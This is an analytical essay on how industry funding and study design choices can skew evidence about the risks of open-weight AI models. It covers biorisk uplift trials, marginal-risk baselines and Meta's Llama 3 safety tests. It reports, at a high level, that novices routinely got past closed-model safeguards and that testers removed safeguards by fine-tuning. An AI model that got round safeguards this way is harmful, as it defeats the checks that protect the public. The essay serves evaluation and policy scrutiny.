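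Whoever designs a trial can also shift its results through the choice of comparison, since a drug looks better beside a low dose of its rival than beside a full one. *Factors Associated with Findings of Published Trials of Drug–Drug Comparisons* examined 192 trials that compared statins, which lower cholesterol, with other drugs. The conclusions favoured the drug under test in 49% of the trials and the comparison drug in 15%. Some of that imbalance may reflect real improvements over older drugs. Readers would need to know who chose the comparison, but only 20 of the 95 trials that declared industry funding described the sponsor's role.

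Researchers also choose what to measure and how strong the evidence has to be. Martin McKee, a public health professor, told the same workshop that the tobacco industry had persuaded epidemiologists to endorse a code of good practice under which they would discount any relative risk below 2. Studies of passive smoking at the time typically found one of about 1.3. According to Bak-Coleman and colleagues, Meta's researchers used a lenient threshold for statistical significance when measuring benefits to well-being, while the company's collaboration with academics on the 2020 election used a stricter one for possible harms. One effect on voting met the lenient threshold but not the stricter one. Either threshold is defensible if researchers apply it to both benefits and harms.

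A company can also leave results unpublished. Philip Morris secretly controlled a German laboratory that carried out more than 800 studies of the smoke from the burning end of a cigarette between 1981 and 1989. McKee and his colleagues found that over 100 animal studies, which showed that this smoke was often more toxic than what a smoker inhales, were never published. Technology companies have more opportunity than most to withhold results, because they collect data on their users every day and their staff generally need permission to publish. Bak-Coleman and colleagues cite a Facebook paper reporting that hate speech fell after the company banned several key accounts. They knew of no published work by Facebook on measures that had failed, and outsiders could not tell how many it had tried.

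The Cochrane review found that industry sponsorship had a larger effect on studies' conclusions than on their results, and that the two agreed less often in sponsored studies. The problem extends to literature reviews, whose authors decide which studies to trust and what to conclude from them. Adam Dunn, who studies conflicts of interest in medicine, told the workshop that in reviews of two influenza drugs, authors with money from the manufacturers were more likely to support giving the drugs to a broader population. Much policy analysis of open-weight models is literature review, so this may be the most relevant medical finding.

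Finally, a sponsor can support honest researchers whose work already suits it, which is the route O'Connor and Callender stressed. Philosophers of science call this industrial selection. Drug companies once funded cardiologists whose methods tended to show that drugs for irregular heartbeats were safe and effective. The money helped these scientists publish and win promotion, and their methods spread. A researcher in this position can truthfully say that the grant didn't change their work, but the literature will still lean towards the sponsor.

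### What researchers have measured in technology and AI

Most studies of industry money in AI count industry ties, which shows how exposed the field is to industry influence but not whether its conclusions have changed. Bosten and Kleinberg (2025), in *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024*, found that 27.65% of natural language processing papers had at least one industry-affiliated author, as did more than a third of those from 2024. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) reports that industry funding rose from under 2% of AI papers in 2015 to over 11% in 2020, and that industry-funded papers increasingly cite one another.

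For *The Grey Hoodie Project*, Abdalla and Abdalla (2021) searched the websites and CVs of computer science professors at Toronto, MIT, Stanford and Berkeley for awards or grants from any of 14 large technology companies. Of the 149 professors whose funding they could determine, 77 (52%) had received such money at some point, as had 19 of the 33 (58%) who had published on AI ethics. They could not classify another 118 professors, including 16 who had published on ethics. If none of those professors had taken company money, the shares would be 29% and 39%, so the data do not support the paper's description, at one point, of the 58% as a majority of AI ethics faculty. The four universities are also among the richest and best connected in the field, so the shares may differ elsewhere.

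Abdalla and Abdalla compared technology companies' funding of universities with that of the tobacco industry, and listed several objections to their own comparison. Most people think that technology companies have done more good than harm, which few would say of cigarettes. Harm from an algorithm is harder to demonstrate than a death from lung cancer. Researchers often can't study a company's systems without its cooperation, so some ties are necessary. The tobacco companies' intentions became clear only when lawsuits released their internal documents. No comparable archive exists for technology companies, so Abdalla and Abdalla did not claim that these companies set out to distort research.

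They also acknowledged choosing tobacco partly for the "negative gut reaction" it provokes, because colleagues had refused to believe that funding could influence them. This makes the comparison less useful as evidence. It can suggest what to look for, such as grants that steer researchers away from studying a product's harms, but finding a similar grant programme at Google does not show that its purpose or effect was similar.

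The best evidence of a skew in technology research concerns social media. In *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026) examined 295 papers from *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and four related journals for authors' recent ties to Meta, X, Google or Microsoft. Ties included funding, employment and papers written with company staff. They found ties for 49% of the papers, but disclosures in only 20%. The top tenth of authors accounted for 79% of the industry support, measured in years of funding or collaboration.

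The team then sorted the papers into five topics according to the sources they cited. Authors with industry ties were unusually common in work on how people share misinformation and unusually rare in work on the dynamics of the platforms themselves. That is what one would expect if companies preferred research about their users to research about their products. But the researchers found no such skew in work on mental health, where the companies also have a lot to lose. They could not tell whether money had changed anyone's interests or had gone to people who already had the right ones. They did not test whether papers with industry ties reached kinder conclusions than independent papers on the same topic, so they did not measure a funding effect in the medical sense. (Two of the four had attended conferences at which Google or Meta paid for accommodation, and their research centre has received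 money from Microsoft.)

In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) compared 9,439 papers on generative AI from five companies and six American universities. They searched the titles and abstracts for words linked to risky uses, such as medicine and finance, and to problems such as misinformation and persuasion. They concluded that companies severely neglect these subjects, which appeared in 4% of corporate papers. The share was only 6% for universities, so the low output from both groups is more striking than the difference between them.

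The detailed counts, which divide each paper among its authors' institutions, suggest that companies publish readily on failures that annoy their customers and less on harms to other people. Companies had 8 papers on misinformation out of 1,527, while universities had 53 out of 3,578, nearly three times the share. The gap in medicine was similar. On accuracy, which covered errors such as hallucinations and faulty code, companies had 24 papers and universities 28, so the corporate share was twice as large. These numbers are small, though, and keyword searches are imprecise. The study also groups Meta with OpenAI and Anthropic, so it cannot show whether companies that release open weights neglect different risks from those that don't.

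*Open Science, Closed Models* (Trišović and Sivaloganathan, 2026) examined whether funding was associated with the use of open-weight models in 104,226 scientific papers that each cited at least one of 590 AI models. About 82% of papers with no identified funding involved an open-weight model. Papers with only public funding were 5 percentage points more likely to involve one, after adjustment for year, field and length. Private funding made no detectable difference, but that category included philanthropic foundations as well as companies.

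Authors who had received credits for a company's cloud services or models were 3.8 points less likely to use open weights. A plausible reason is that credits work only on the vendor's own platform, whereas a donated chip can run any model. The finding is fragile, since the difference halved when the researchers accounted for model size and lost statistical significance when they kept only papers with complete information on the authors' countries. Even if the finding is right, it concerns which models scientists use, and using a closed model because the credits were free does not imply any conclusion about whether open models are dangerous.

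Nobody appears to have measured a funding effect in studies of open-weight risk. Medical researchers measure such effects by collecting studies of the same question, having people who don't know who funded each study classify its conclusions, and comparing the results according to what each sponsor stood to gain. There may not yet be enough comparable studies on open-weight risk to do this. The hand surgery review shows how easily a small sample can miss an effect of the size found in medicine.

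Critics have charged that Open Philanthropy, a large funder of work on AI risk, paid for studies of biological risk in order to support a ban on open source AI. A commenter on the forum LessWrong, posting as james smith 4, replied that the same funder had supported research arguing that AI is not an important contributor to that risk. The example refutes the claim that the funder always gets the answer it wants, but it doesn't show whether researchers funded by Open Philanthropy find danger more often than others do, which is what matters in judging a funding effect.

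### A worked example of discounting

No measured figure exists, so this example uses invented ones to show how a discount for industry funding works. Suppose that a study can report either "added risk" or "no added risk" from releasing a model. When there is no added risk, unsponsored studies report none 90% of the time, and studies paid for by the developer do so 95% of the time. When there is added risk, unsponsored studies still report none 30% of the time, and developer-funded studies do so 60% of the time.

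Suppose that 100 of 200 releases add risk and 100 do not. Unsponsored studies would report no added risk for 90 of the harmless releases and 30 of the risky ones. Of those 120 reports, 90 would be right, so a reader who began with even odds should now be 75% confident that the release adds no risk. Sponsored studies would report no added risk for 95 of the harmless releases and 60 of the risky ones, so only 95 of those 155 reports, or about 61%, would be right. A sponsored report of no added risk is still evidence, but it should raise the reader's confidence by only 11 percentage points, compared with 25 for an unsponsored one.

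The same figures give answers for other cases:

| What the reader learns, starting from 50% | Confidence that there is no added risk |
|---|---|
| One unsponsored study reports no added risk | 75% |
| One sponsored study reports no added risk | 61% |
| Two independent sponsored studies both report no added risk | 71% |
| The sponsor ran two studies and would publish only a reassuring one, which it did | 54% |
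| One unsponsored study reports added risk | 12.5% |
| One sponsored study reports added risk | 11% |

Two sponsored studies provide slightly less evidence than one unsponsored study, even if their errors are independent. If the same company paid for both and both used the same weak comparison, the second adds very little. Selective publication is a bigger problem. If a sponsor can run two studies and withhold the unfavorable one, a reassuring result provides almost no evidence, however well the published study was done. A sponsored study that reports a danger is at least as credible as an unsponsored one, because the sponsor had reason to want a different result.

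Using the Cochrane review to mark down every sponsored result by a quarter or so would be a mistake. In the example of 200 releases, sponsored studies are reassuring 77.5% of the time and unsponsored studies 60% of the time, a ratio of 1.29. This is close to the ratio for drugs, yet each report loses much of its value.

But the same ratio could arise without bias. Suppose that sponsored studies were as accurate as unsponsored ones, but companies commissioned them mainly for models they had good reason to think were safe. If about 79% of those models added no risk, sponsored studies would again be reassuring 77.5% of the time, and about 92% of the reassuring reports would be right. Readers cannot tell these two situations apart from the ratio of favourable results alone. They need to know how often a sponsored study would report no risk when a risk existed, which they can estimate by looking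 at which choices the sponsor controlled.

### Judging the study or the funder

Many researchers object on principle to discounting results because of who funded them. They argue that rejecting a claim because of its source is ad hominem, and that an experiment can be well run whoever pays for it. Jonathan Sterne, a medical statistician, defended a version of this view when colleagues proposed adding funding to the checklist that Cochrane's reviewers use to judge bias in trials. In *Why the Cochrane risk of bias tool should not include funding source* (2013), he pointed out that drug company trials are usually run by highly skilled and experienced professionals. A rule that automatically marked such trials as biased would penalise some of the most careful work in medicine.

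The objection is right about arguments that a reader can check in full. If a company's economist offers a proof, the only question is whether the proof is valid. But a reader has to take much of an experiment on trust, including which versions of a test the researchers tried first and which results they left out. McKee told the National Academies workshop that it was "very naïve" to judge a paper only by its methods and results, since the important part may be what nobody can see. The Cochrane review gives his argument some support, because sponsored trials had more favourable results even though Sterne was correct that they are technically good.

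Companies also question research because of who funded it when doing so serves their interests. Abdalla and Abdalla recount that Google questioned a nonprofit's research on Google's influence solely because one of the funders was Oracle, which had an incentive to hurt Google. Google had a fair reason to be sceptical, but Oracle's funding was not proof that any particular finding was false.

*The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026), a review of evidence on AI coding tools, assesses the rigour of studies separately from their funding. It describes GitHub's controlled studies of its own coding assistant as methodologically rigorous, notes that GitHub paid for them, and relies on independently funded research where it can. This is sensible, but it would help readers more to know which decisions GitHub made about the studies. If the company chose the programming tasks, for example, the results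 could be accurate for those tasks but misleading about others.

Readers should give more weight to a study's methods than to its funding when they can check the choices through which a sponsor might have influenced the result. A detailed plan published before the work began makes it harder to change a threshold afterwards. A complete record of the tests rules out unreported results, provided that someone other than the sponsor can confirm it is complete. The original funding hardly matters if outsiders repeat the experiment and get the same answer, and public weights make the experiment easier to repeat.

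Independence also doesn't make a bad study reliable. An unsponsored test could be so crude that it reports no added risk for 80% of harmless releases and 70% of dangerous ones. If a reader thought a release was 50% likely to be harmless, a report of no added risk would raise that estimate only to 53%. The sponsored study in the example above would shift the estimate much more, so an official who preferred the unsponsored test for its independence would be choosing the worse evidence.

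Even a sponsored study that passes all these checks covers only the question its sponsor was willing to fund. For example, outsiders could repeat a developer's test of whether a model helps beginners with a dangerous task and confirm every figure, but they would not learn how much the model helps experts.

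## Checking a study of marginal risk

The marginal risk of a release is the difference between two quantities:

marginal risk = expected harm with the release − expected harm without it

Expected harm is the average harm across possible outcomes, weighted by their probability. For one kind of misuse, it is roughly the product of three things that a release can change: the number of people who try, the share who succeed, and the damage each success causes.

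The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) notes that studies of marginal risk are often called "uplift studies". An uplift study compares how well people do a harmful task, or a safe substitute for one, with and without an AI model. Most such experiments measure only the share of participants who succeed. Uplift studies can't show how many people would attempt the task in earnest or what damage they would do. If free, private access to a model led more people to try, a release could add risk without improving anyone's chances of success.

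### Six steps for assessing a release

In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) divide the assessment of a misuse risk into six steps. They adapted the method from threat modelling, which computer security specialists use to work out who might attack a system and how. They then scored seven earlier studies, each on a different kind of misuse. The table shows the steps and the scores for a 2023 paper in which Gopal and colleagues asked whether releasing the weights of future models would give many people access to pandemic agents.

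| Step | What a study should establish | Score for the pandemic paper |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | Who would misuse the model, how, and with what resources | Covered |
| Existing risk | How much of this harm happens without open models | Missing |
| Existing defences | What already prevents or limits it | Partly covered |
| Evidence of marginal risk | What the model adds to other tools, including closed models | Missing |
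| Ease of defence | Whether society could adapt to the added risk | Missing |
| Uncertainty and assumptions | What would have to be true for the conclusion to hold | Missing |

Only one of the seven studies, on computer-generated child sexual abuse material, covered every step. Four others, on phishing, malware, disinformation and pandemics, gave no evidence of marginal risk.

Kapoor and colleagues stress that a study with a low score may still be right, but it cannot show by itself that open models add risk. The scores are also a little harsh. The team did not limit the review to studies that compared open models with something else, so some of the seven lost marks for omitting a comparison they were not designed to make.

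The team also tried the framework on two threats. It judged the marginal risk low for automated searches for software flaws, which attackers and defenders had both used for years. For sexual images of real people made without their consent, it found considerable marginal risk and no good defence. The team made the first judgement in February 2024 and assumed that defenders would keep better access than attackers to the best tools, so applying that judgement to later models would require redoing the analysis.

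### Who wrote the framework

The paper has 25 authors. Eight had ties to organisations that release, host or promote open models:

- Joelle Pineau worked at Meta.
- Yacine Jernite worked at Hugging Face.
- Peter Cihon worked at GitHub, a Microsoft company where programmers share code.
- Stella Biderman and Aviya Skowron worked at EleutherAI, a nonprofit that trains and releases open models.
- Victor Storchan worked at Mozilla AI.
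- Stefano Maffulli worked at the Open Source Initiative, which decides which licences count as open source.
- Percy Liang gave only his Stanford post, but Together AI lists him as a founder.

The other 17, including both lead authors, gave universities, think tanks and other nonprofits as their affiliations. Nobody listed OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

Seven of the eight ties are visible on the first page, beside a note that the authors do not speak for their employers. The acknowledgements name three funders: a programme at Schmidt Futures, the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation and Stanford's Hoffman-Yee grants. There is no statement of competing interests. The paper even gives Together as an example of a company that hosts open models, without mentioning that one of the authors co-founded it. Liang and several of the same colleagues had disclosed this tie a few months earlier in their index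 of developers' transparency, so the omission looks like a difference in how much care the two papers took over disclosure. (Liang has since acquired another interest in the subject. Common Crawl's *Percy Liang* describes him as a co-founder of Marin, which aims to build frontier models fully in the open.)

The industry ties do not make it wrong to measure risk against a baseline. Anyone deciding whether to allow a release needs to know what would change as a result, which requires a baseline. If the only test were whether something could help someone do harm, a university library would count as a biological risk. The method can also produce results that developers dislike, as it did for sexual images. People who worry a good deal about open weights use it too. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) recommends comparing each release with existing tools and closed models,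 and criticizes most evaluations for still failing to do this systematically.

A reader can check the logic of the six steps without trusting the people who proposed them. The choice of the seven studies and the scores require more trust, although the paper explains each score. The framework covers known kinds of deliberate misuse. It leaves out accidents, unforeseen risks and the possibility of AI systems escaping human control, and it does not weigh benefits against harms. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits and say the framework is not a complete method for deciding whether to release a model. A company that treated it as one would overlook several reasons for caution.

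### How the baseline changes the answer

Suppose researchers give novices a laboratory task, and 12% succeed with web search alone, 14% with a closed model, and 15% with a new open-weight model. The open-weight model adds 3 percentage points over a baseline of web search and 1 point over a baseline of the closed model. Both figures are correct, but a company that wants to release the model will prefer to report 1 point, and a competitor that wants regulators to block it will prefer 3.

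The better baseline depends on whether a malicious person could get the closed model to help. If its safeguards stopped all malicious users, they would have only web search, and the open model would raise their success rate by 3 percentage points. If the safeguards stopped half of them, their average success rate without the open model would be 13%, and the open model would raise it by 2 percentage points.

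Evidence on this point supports the stricter comparison with closed models, at least for 2025. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices access to leading closed models, and about 90% of the novices reported no difficulty getting past the safeguards. But the developer of a closed model can strengthen its safeguards or ban users later, so a 1-point gap on the day the open model comes out could widen.

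The number of attempts, which no uplift study can measure, can matter more than either baseline. If 1,000 people tried the task, 140 would succeed with the closed model and 150 with the open one. But if the open model's privacy and low cost drew in another 200 people, 180 of the 1,200 would succeed, and the release would have added 40 successes instead of 10.

Differences this small are also very hard to detect. A trial would need about 2,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of finding the 3-point difference at the usual threshold of statistical significance, and more than 19,000 in each group for the 1-point difference. A finding of "no significant difference" in a study with 100 participants is compatible with either figure, though a sponsor may present it as proof of safety.

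### When small increases add up

Suppose a regulator permits any release that adds no more than 3 points to what people can already do. Five models come out in turn, each adding 2 points.

| Release | Novices who succeed | Added to the previous model | Added to web search |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 14% | 2 points | 2 points |
| Second | 16% | 2 points | 4 points |
| Third | 18% | 2 points | 6 points |
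| Fourth | 20% | 2 points | 8 points |
| Fifth | 22% | 2 points | 10 points |

Every release passes, but together they add 10 points, more than three times the limit. The *International AI Safety Report* also warns against adding one small marginal risk to another indefinitely. *Marginal risk is BS*, a LessWrong post, points out that a developer can make any increase acceptable by splitting it into smaller steps, and that ten developers each adding a little raise the total ten times as fast as one.

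*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* gives names to the two right-hand columns. A post-AI baseline includes the riskiest models already available, and a pre-AI baseline includes only older technology, such as what existed in 2023. The paper reviewed AI developers' safety policies and found that the developers were inconsistent about which baseline they meant. This is a problem for readers because a company could switch baselines without changing the wording of its published threshold.

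GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* considers what happens when a company relaxes its own precautions because a rival has done so. Standards could slip gradually, or all at once if one company's decision leads the others to follow. The usual justification, that the harm would happen anyway, fails for some risks. For example, the number of people who receive bad medical advice from a chatbot probably rises with its number of users, whatever other companies do.

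The best reply from defenders of the marginal approach is that refusing the fifth release would prevent only 2 points of added risk, because the first four models are already on people's computers. This is true for a decision about the fifth release alone, but the developers of the second, third and fourth models could have made the same argument, and each release then became part of the next developer's baseline. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* describes such a case. OpenAI released its gpt-oss models in August 2025 after concluding that they were not substantially more dangerous than existing ones. Within weeks, DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar ability without publishing comparable evaluations.

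The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, acknowledges that comparisons with the latest models may lead to "risk creep". It adds that a fixed baseline could handicap a developer whose rivals use weaker safeguards. This possible disadvantage is a good reason to apply the same limit to everyone, but it does not show that the total risk is acceptable.

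Another reply is that defences improve too. If better defences halved the damage from each success while the success rate rose from 12% to 22%, expected harm would fall slightly. The fifth step of the framework covers this, but someone has to show that the defences have improved. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released*, argues that open weights reduce one large risk, AI systems escaping human control, because researchers outside the companies can study and modify them. The post concedes that the size of this benefit depends on difficult quantitative questions. The benefit would also do little to offset help given to a novice in a laboratory.

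The two baselines suit different decisions. An official deciding about a single model needs the 2-point figure, while an official writing a rule for all future models needs the 10-point figure. A careful study would report both, or at least give readers enough data to calculate the one it leaves out.

### Other choices that can favour a sponsor

Kapoor and colleagues complain that researchers often group separate threats under "cybersecurity", although the risk from writing malware may differ greatly from the risk from finding software flaws. A sponsor could commission an honest study of whichever threat suits it, then advertise the conclusion as if it covered them all.

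*Skill of the attacker.* A model may save experts months of work but be useless to beginners, or the reverse. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) cites estimates that only about 30,000 people worldwide have the skills and materials to carry out a biological attack. Helping a few of them a little is a very different risk from helping millions of novices a little. In 2024 OpenAI reported that its o1 model could help experts plan the reproduction of a known biological threat but did not enable non-experts to create one. A study limited to either group would have missed one of these results.

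*Time horizon.* CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, noted in early 2024 that some people who favoured opening then-current models might oppose opening later ones. The marginal risk of a single model also depends on the period studied. A test on the day of release misses whatever people later achieve by modifying the model or connecting it to better tools. Over several years, however, the release may look less important, because another developer would probably have published something similar. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that open-weight models lag 6 to 12 months behind the best closed ones. If so, opening a frontier model today might bring a danger forward by less than a year, though that time could still be valuable for preparing defences.

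Researchers who agree on the evidence can still disagree about who bears the burden of proof. Kapoor and colleagues want governments to consider further intervention once researchers have shown that the marginal risk is significant. Peppin and colleagues open their conclusion with Carl Sagan's remark that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. Özcan and colleagues reply, in effect, that the absence of a catastrophe so far is not evidence of safety, and that waiting for clear proof of harm could be a serious mistake. Zhang and colleagues want developers to show that their models do not make dangerous biology easier, or else to add much stronger safeguards. When the evidence is thin, the side that has to supply the proof will usually lose, so a reader should check where a study places the burden before looking at its data.

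### A review led from Cohere's research lab

*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* reviews other people's studies. Four of its 13 authors, including the first and the last, worked for Cohere or Mistral, which both release open-weight models. Most of the others worked at universities or the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body. The paper lists no funder, although Cohere presumably paid its staff for their time.

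The study covers two ways AI might increase biological risk: language models that help people find information and plan, and specialised tools that help them design biological material. It identified four experiments on language models.

| Study | Participants | Compared with web search? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soice and colleagues, 2023 | 9 to 12 students | No | Models might help |
| RAND, 2024 | 45 people with varied expertise | Yes | No significant difference |
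| OpenAI, 2024 | 50 biology PhDs and 50 undergraduates | Yes | No significant difference |
| Anthropic, 2024 | Not reported | Yes | "Minor uplift", significance unclear |

Peppin and colleagues concluded that the language models then available did not meaningfully increase the risk of an attack compared with internet access alone. They also argued that gathering information is only an early stage of an attack. An attacker would still need materials, equipment and practical skill, and nobody had tested whether a model's help with planning carried over to the later stages. They warned against dismissing the danger and called for further tests of future models.

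The point about later stages is sound regardless of who makes it. The table does not fully support the conclusion about current models, because a non-significant increase in studies with 45 and 100 participants is weak evidence that the increase is "not meaningful". The paper also states that every study with a web-search baseline found a non-significant increase, although its own table lists the significance of Anthropic's result as unclear. Both slips favour the companies that employed some of the authors. So does the recommendation to direct attention towards models built for biology instead of all general-purpose models, since Cohere sells general-purpose models.

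Cohere takes a similar view in its own safety policy. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes the policy as finding studies of catastrophic risk limited in their "methodological maturity and transparency", a phrase that also appears in the paper's abstract. The company says it concentrates on risks that are "known, measurable, or observable today". The paper's finding therefore supported a position with commercial value to Cohere. This doesn't show that Cohere dictated the conclusion, and the paper's independent co-authors had every opportunity to object.

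The experiments are now out of date because they used GPT-4, Claude 3 and older models. By 2025, according to Zhang and colleagues, the leading model outperformed 94% of expert virologists on a test of practical troubleshooting in their own specialities. The review's criticism of weak methods still applies, but its reassurance about "current" models doesn't extend to newer ones.

### A study that found a large effect

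Zhang and colleagues reported much greater uplift. Fifteen of the 19 authors did the work for Scale AI or SecureBio, and the acknowledgements name no outside funder. Scale AI sells data and testing services to AI developers. Its commercial interest is hard to predict because it both counts closed-model companies among its customers and is 49% owned by Meta, which bought its stake in June 2025. SecureBio is a nonprofit that works to prevent engineered pandemics. It has no model to sell, but a finding that AI added little to the danger would be awkward for it. One of its staff also led the work on a virology test used in the study.

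The researchers compared novices with access to several leading models to novices with only the internet. Ten people without science backgrounds answered written questions on biology, alternating between the two conditions. Another 47 people, who had programming experience, usually each did one longer computer-based task under a single condition. Participants had up to 13 hours for some tasks.

The headline claim that novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87) is based on an odds ratio, which compares the number of right answers for each wrong one. Accuracy itself rose by about 12 percentage points, from about 5% to a little over 17%, which is roughly three and a half times as high. On three of the four tests with expert scores, the assisted novices beat experts who had used only the internet.

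This is strong evidence that models help novices answer difficult questions, but weaker evidence about attacks, because participants did no laboratory work. The researchers tried to rule out cheating by pointing out that most participants who answered written questions were paid by the hour, with no bonus for good results. That also gave people without models little reason to persist with a hard question, which may have made the baseline too low.

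One of the eight sets of tasks shows how much the baseline matters. Everyone who attempted it received the scientific paper it was based on, and novices without models scored 58%, while those with models scored 53%. The researchers suggest that supplying the paper meant participants had to interpret the right source rather than find it, which may have removed the models' advantage. They also report errors in running this test, so its result is weak evidence. Across the study, they think that correcting major errors may explain more of the models' benefit than gathering information does.

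The paper concludes that models can substantially increase the number of people able to use biological expertise. A sponsor that favours restrictions could fairly quote this conclusion if it added that all the tasks were done on a computer.

### The 2026 laboratory trial

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether LLMs help novices do laboratory work. Between June and August 2025, 153 people with little experience worked alone in a real laboratory on five harmless tasks that together resemble the steps of making a virus. Half, chosen at random, had only the internet. The others also had the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off. Each group had 39 four-hour sessions.

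The Frontier Model Forum, the biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio and the David and Lucile Packard Foundation funded the trial. Staff from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon helped design or run it. This mix of backers makes it hard to say which result they wanted as a group. AI companies benefit if their models look safe, but those that sell closed models could also use a finding of danger to argue against open ones.

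Hong and colleagues describe the funders' role better than most AI papers do. The funders advised on the design but had no authority over it. However, two of them each had a representative on the ten-member advisory board that authorised publication, so they had some say in whether the results appeared. The paper declares no competing interests, which readers should consider alongside the long list of company staff in the acknowledgements.

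Several precautions limited anyone's ability to influence the results. The researchers registered their plan before the trial began and finished their analysis plan before learning who had been in which group. The people judging the samples did not know the group assignments either. The team did lower one threshold for success after the trial, but before learning the assignments, and published its reasons.

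Four of the 77 people with models (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, as did five of the 76 without them (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62, so the models might have cut the success rate by three quarters or more than doubled it. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%. Because so few people succeeded, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

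Other measures suggested that models might help. Of the people with models, 69% succeeded in growing cells, compared with 55% of those without, a difference just short of statistical significance. People with models also got further at 21 of 22 intermediate stages. In an analysis they had not planned in advance, the researchers pooled all the tasks and estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

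One sponsor could therefore quote "no significant difference" and another "a 40% increase", and both would be accurate. The results suggest that mid-2025 models probably helped novices somewhat, and that a very large average effect was unlikely. Hong and colleagues conclude that the models did not substantially increase completion of complex procedures. They caution against treating the result as a worst case, because their novices often struggled to get good help from the models. Four in ten never uploaded a picture for a model to examine, and both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource.

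### What these studies leave out about open weights

Zhang and colleagues tested mainly closed models, and Hong and colleagues tested only closed models. Both used web search as the baseline, so their results measure what AI adds to the internet. Neither study measured what an open release adds to the closed models people can already use, which is the difference a decision about open weights would change.

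Trials of closed models can still support an indirect estimate for open ones. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) cites OpenAI's own finding that its open-weight gpt-oss-120b scored only 1.2 percentage points below its leading closed model on practical biology questions. Open models from DeepSeek and Moonshot did about as well. If open models trail closed ones by a year or less, those available in late 2026 are probably at least as capable as the closed models in the 2025 trial. Novices using them might gain at least as much, and a change in the model, its tools or people's skill in using it could make the old estimate too low.

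A study of marginal risk should test modified versions of an open model, as Casper and colleagues recommend, because users can fine-tune the model for harmful purposes. A trial would need at least three groups: people with web search, people with the best closed model under its normal safeguards, and people with an open model after someone has seriously tried to remove its safeguards and improve its abilities.

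## Checking a developer's own safety tests

Before a developer releases a model, it usually decides which dangers to test for, designs and runs the tests, sets the pass mark and writes the report. It has also spent heavily on the model and wants to release it. Its tests can still be good evidence, and they are often the only ones anyone runs while there is time to change the plan. These checks go roughly in order of importance:

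1. Did the developer fix the pass mark beforehand? A company that chooses its threshold after seeing the scores can always pass. Look for a dated figure and, if there are several tests, a rule for combining them.
2. Did it test the model as a determined user could modify it, or only as shipped? A shipped model may refuse every harmful request and still be dangerous after someone has altered it.
3. How strong was the elicitation, meaning the effort testers put into drawing out the most a model can do? Poor tools or too few attempts make a capable model look weak.
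4. What did the developer compare the model with? The choice of baseline can change the answer, as it does in any study of marginal risk.
5. Who outside the company saw the data? A reviewer who reads a draft can criticise the design, but only someone with the full results can notice a missing one.
6. What did the developer leave out? It may have skipped a threat, a type of attacker or an unflattering test.

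### Meta's tests of Llama 3

Meta released the weights of Llama 3 405B in July 2024 with a technical paper, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, which describes two uplift studies. The model is obsolete, but developers still cite findings of "no significant uplift", and these studies show how many questions such a finding can leave unanswered.

In the first study, which was about hacking, 62 Meta employees volunteered, half of them with experience of attacking computer systems. Each person tried one challenge with only the internet, then another of similar difficulty with the model as well. *CYBERSECEVAL 3*, a companion paper from Meta (Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2024), reports that novices gained marginally and that the model did not significantly increase the share of attacks that people completed.

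Wan and colleagues acknowledge that success rates varied so much between people that the study could detect only large effects. With 31 novices, a study like this has an 80% chance of detecting an average improvement only if the improvement is at least about half the standard deviation of individuals' changes between challenges. Participants also had the model only in the second challenge. Practice could have made the model look more helpful than it was, while tiredness or a slightly harder second challenge could have hidden a real benefit. Meta could have reduced this problem by giving half the participants the model in the first challenge instead.

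In the second study, pairs of people with little or moderate training had six hours to plan a fictitious chemical or biological attack. Some pairs had only the internet, and others also had Llama 3 with search tools and a library of scientific papers. Experts scored the plans. Meta found no significant uplift and judged the risk of release to be low, but it did not publish the number of pairs or their scores. It said it had checked that the sample was large enough, but readers cannot verify this.

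Neither paper gave a figure for how much uplift would have stopped the release. Wan and colleagues used a version of Llama 3 without the usual safety training to test deceptive emails that trick people into opening malicious files. But in a simulated ransomware attack, they did not fine-tune the model or give it better tools, which they list as limitations.

The email test also shows the baseline problem. The researchers ran 250 simulated conversations in which another AI model played the victim, and human graders scored a small sample for persuasiveness. On a five-point scale, OpenAI's closed GPT-4 Turbo averaged 2.90, Llama 3 405B 2.62 and the open-weight Mixtral 8x22B 1.53. The researchers concluded that Llama 3 was unlikely to present a greater risk than existing alternatives. But OpenAI could ban people who used GPT-4 Turbo this way, while a criminal running a private copy of Llama 3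 could leave out Llama Guard 3, the filter Meta recommended.

Meta published all the automated tests, so outsiders could rerun them on Llama 3 or any other model. It also reported some unfavorable results, such as Llama 3 405B scoring 23% higher than GPT-4 Turbo at exploiting flaws in small programs. The two studies with human participants, which bear most directly on uplift, were the hardest for others to repeat.

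### OpenAI's worst-case study

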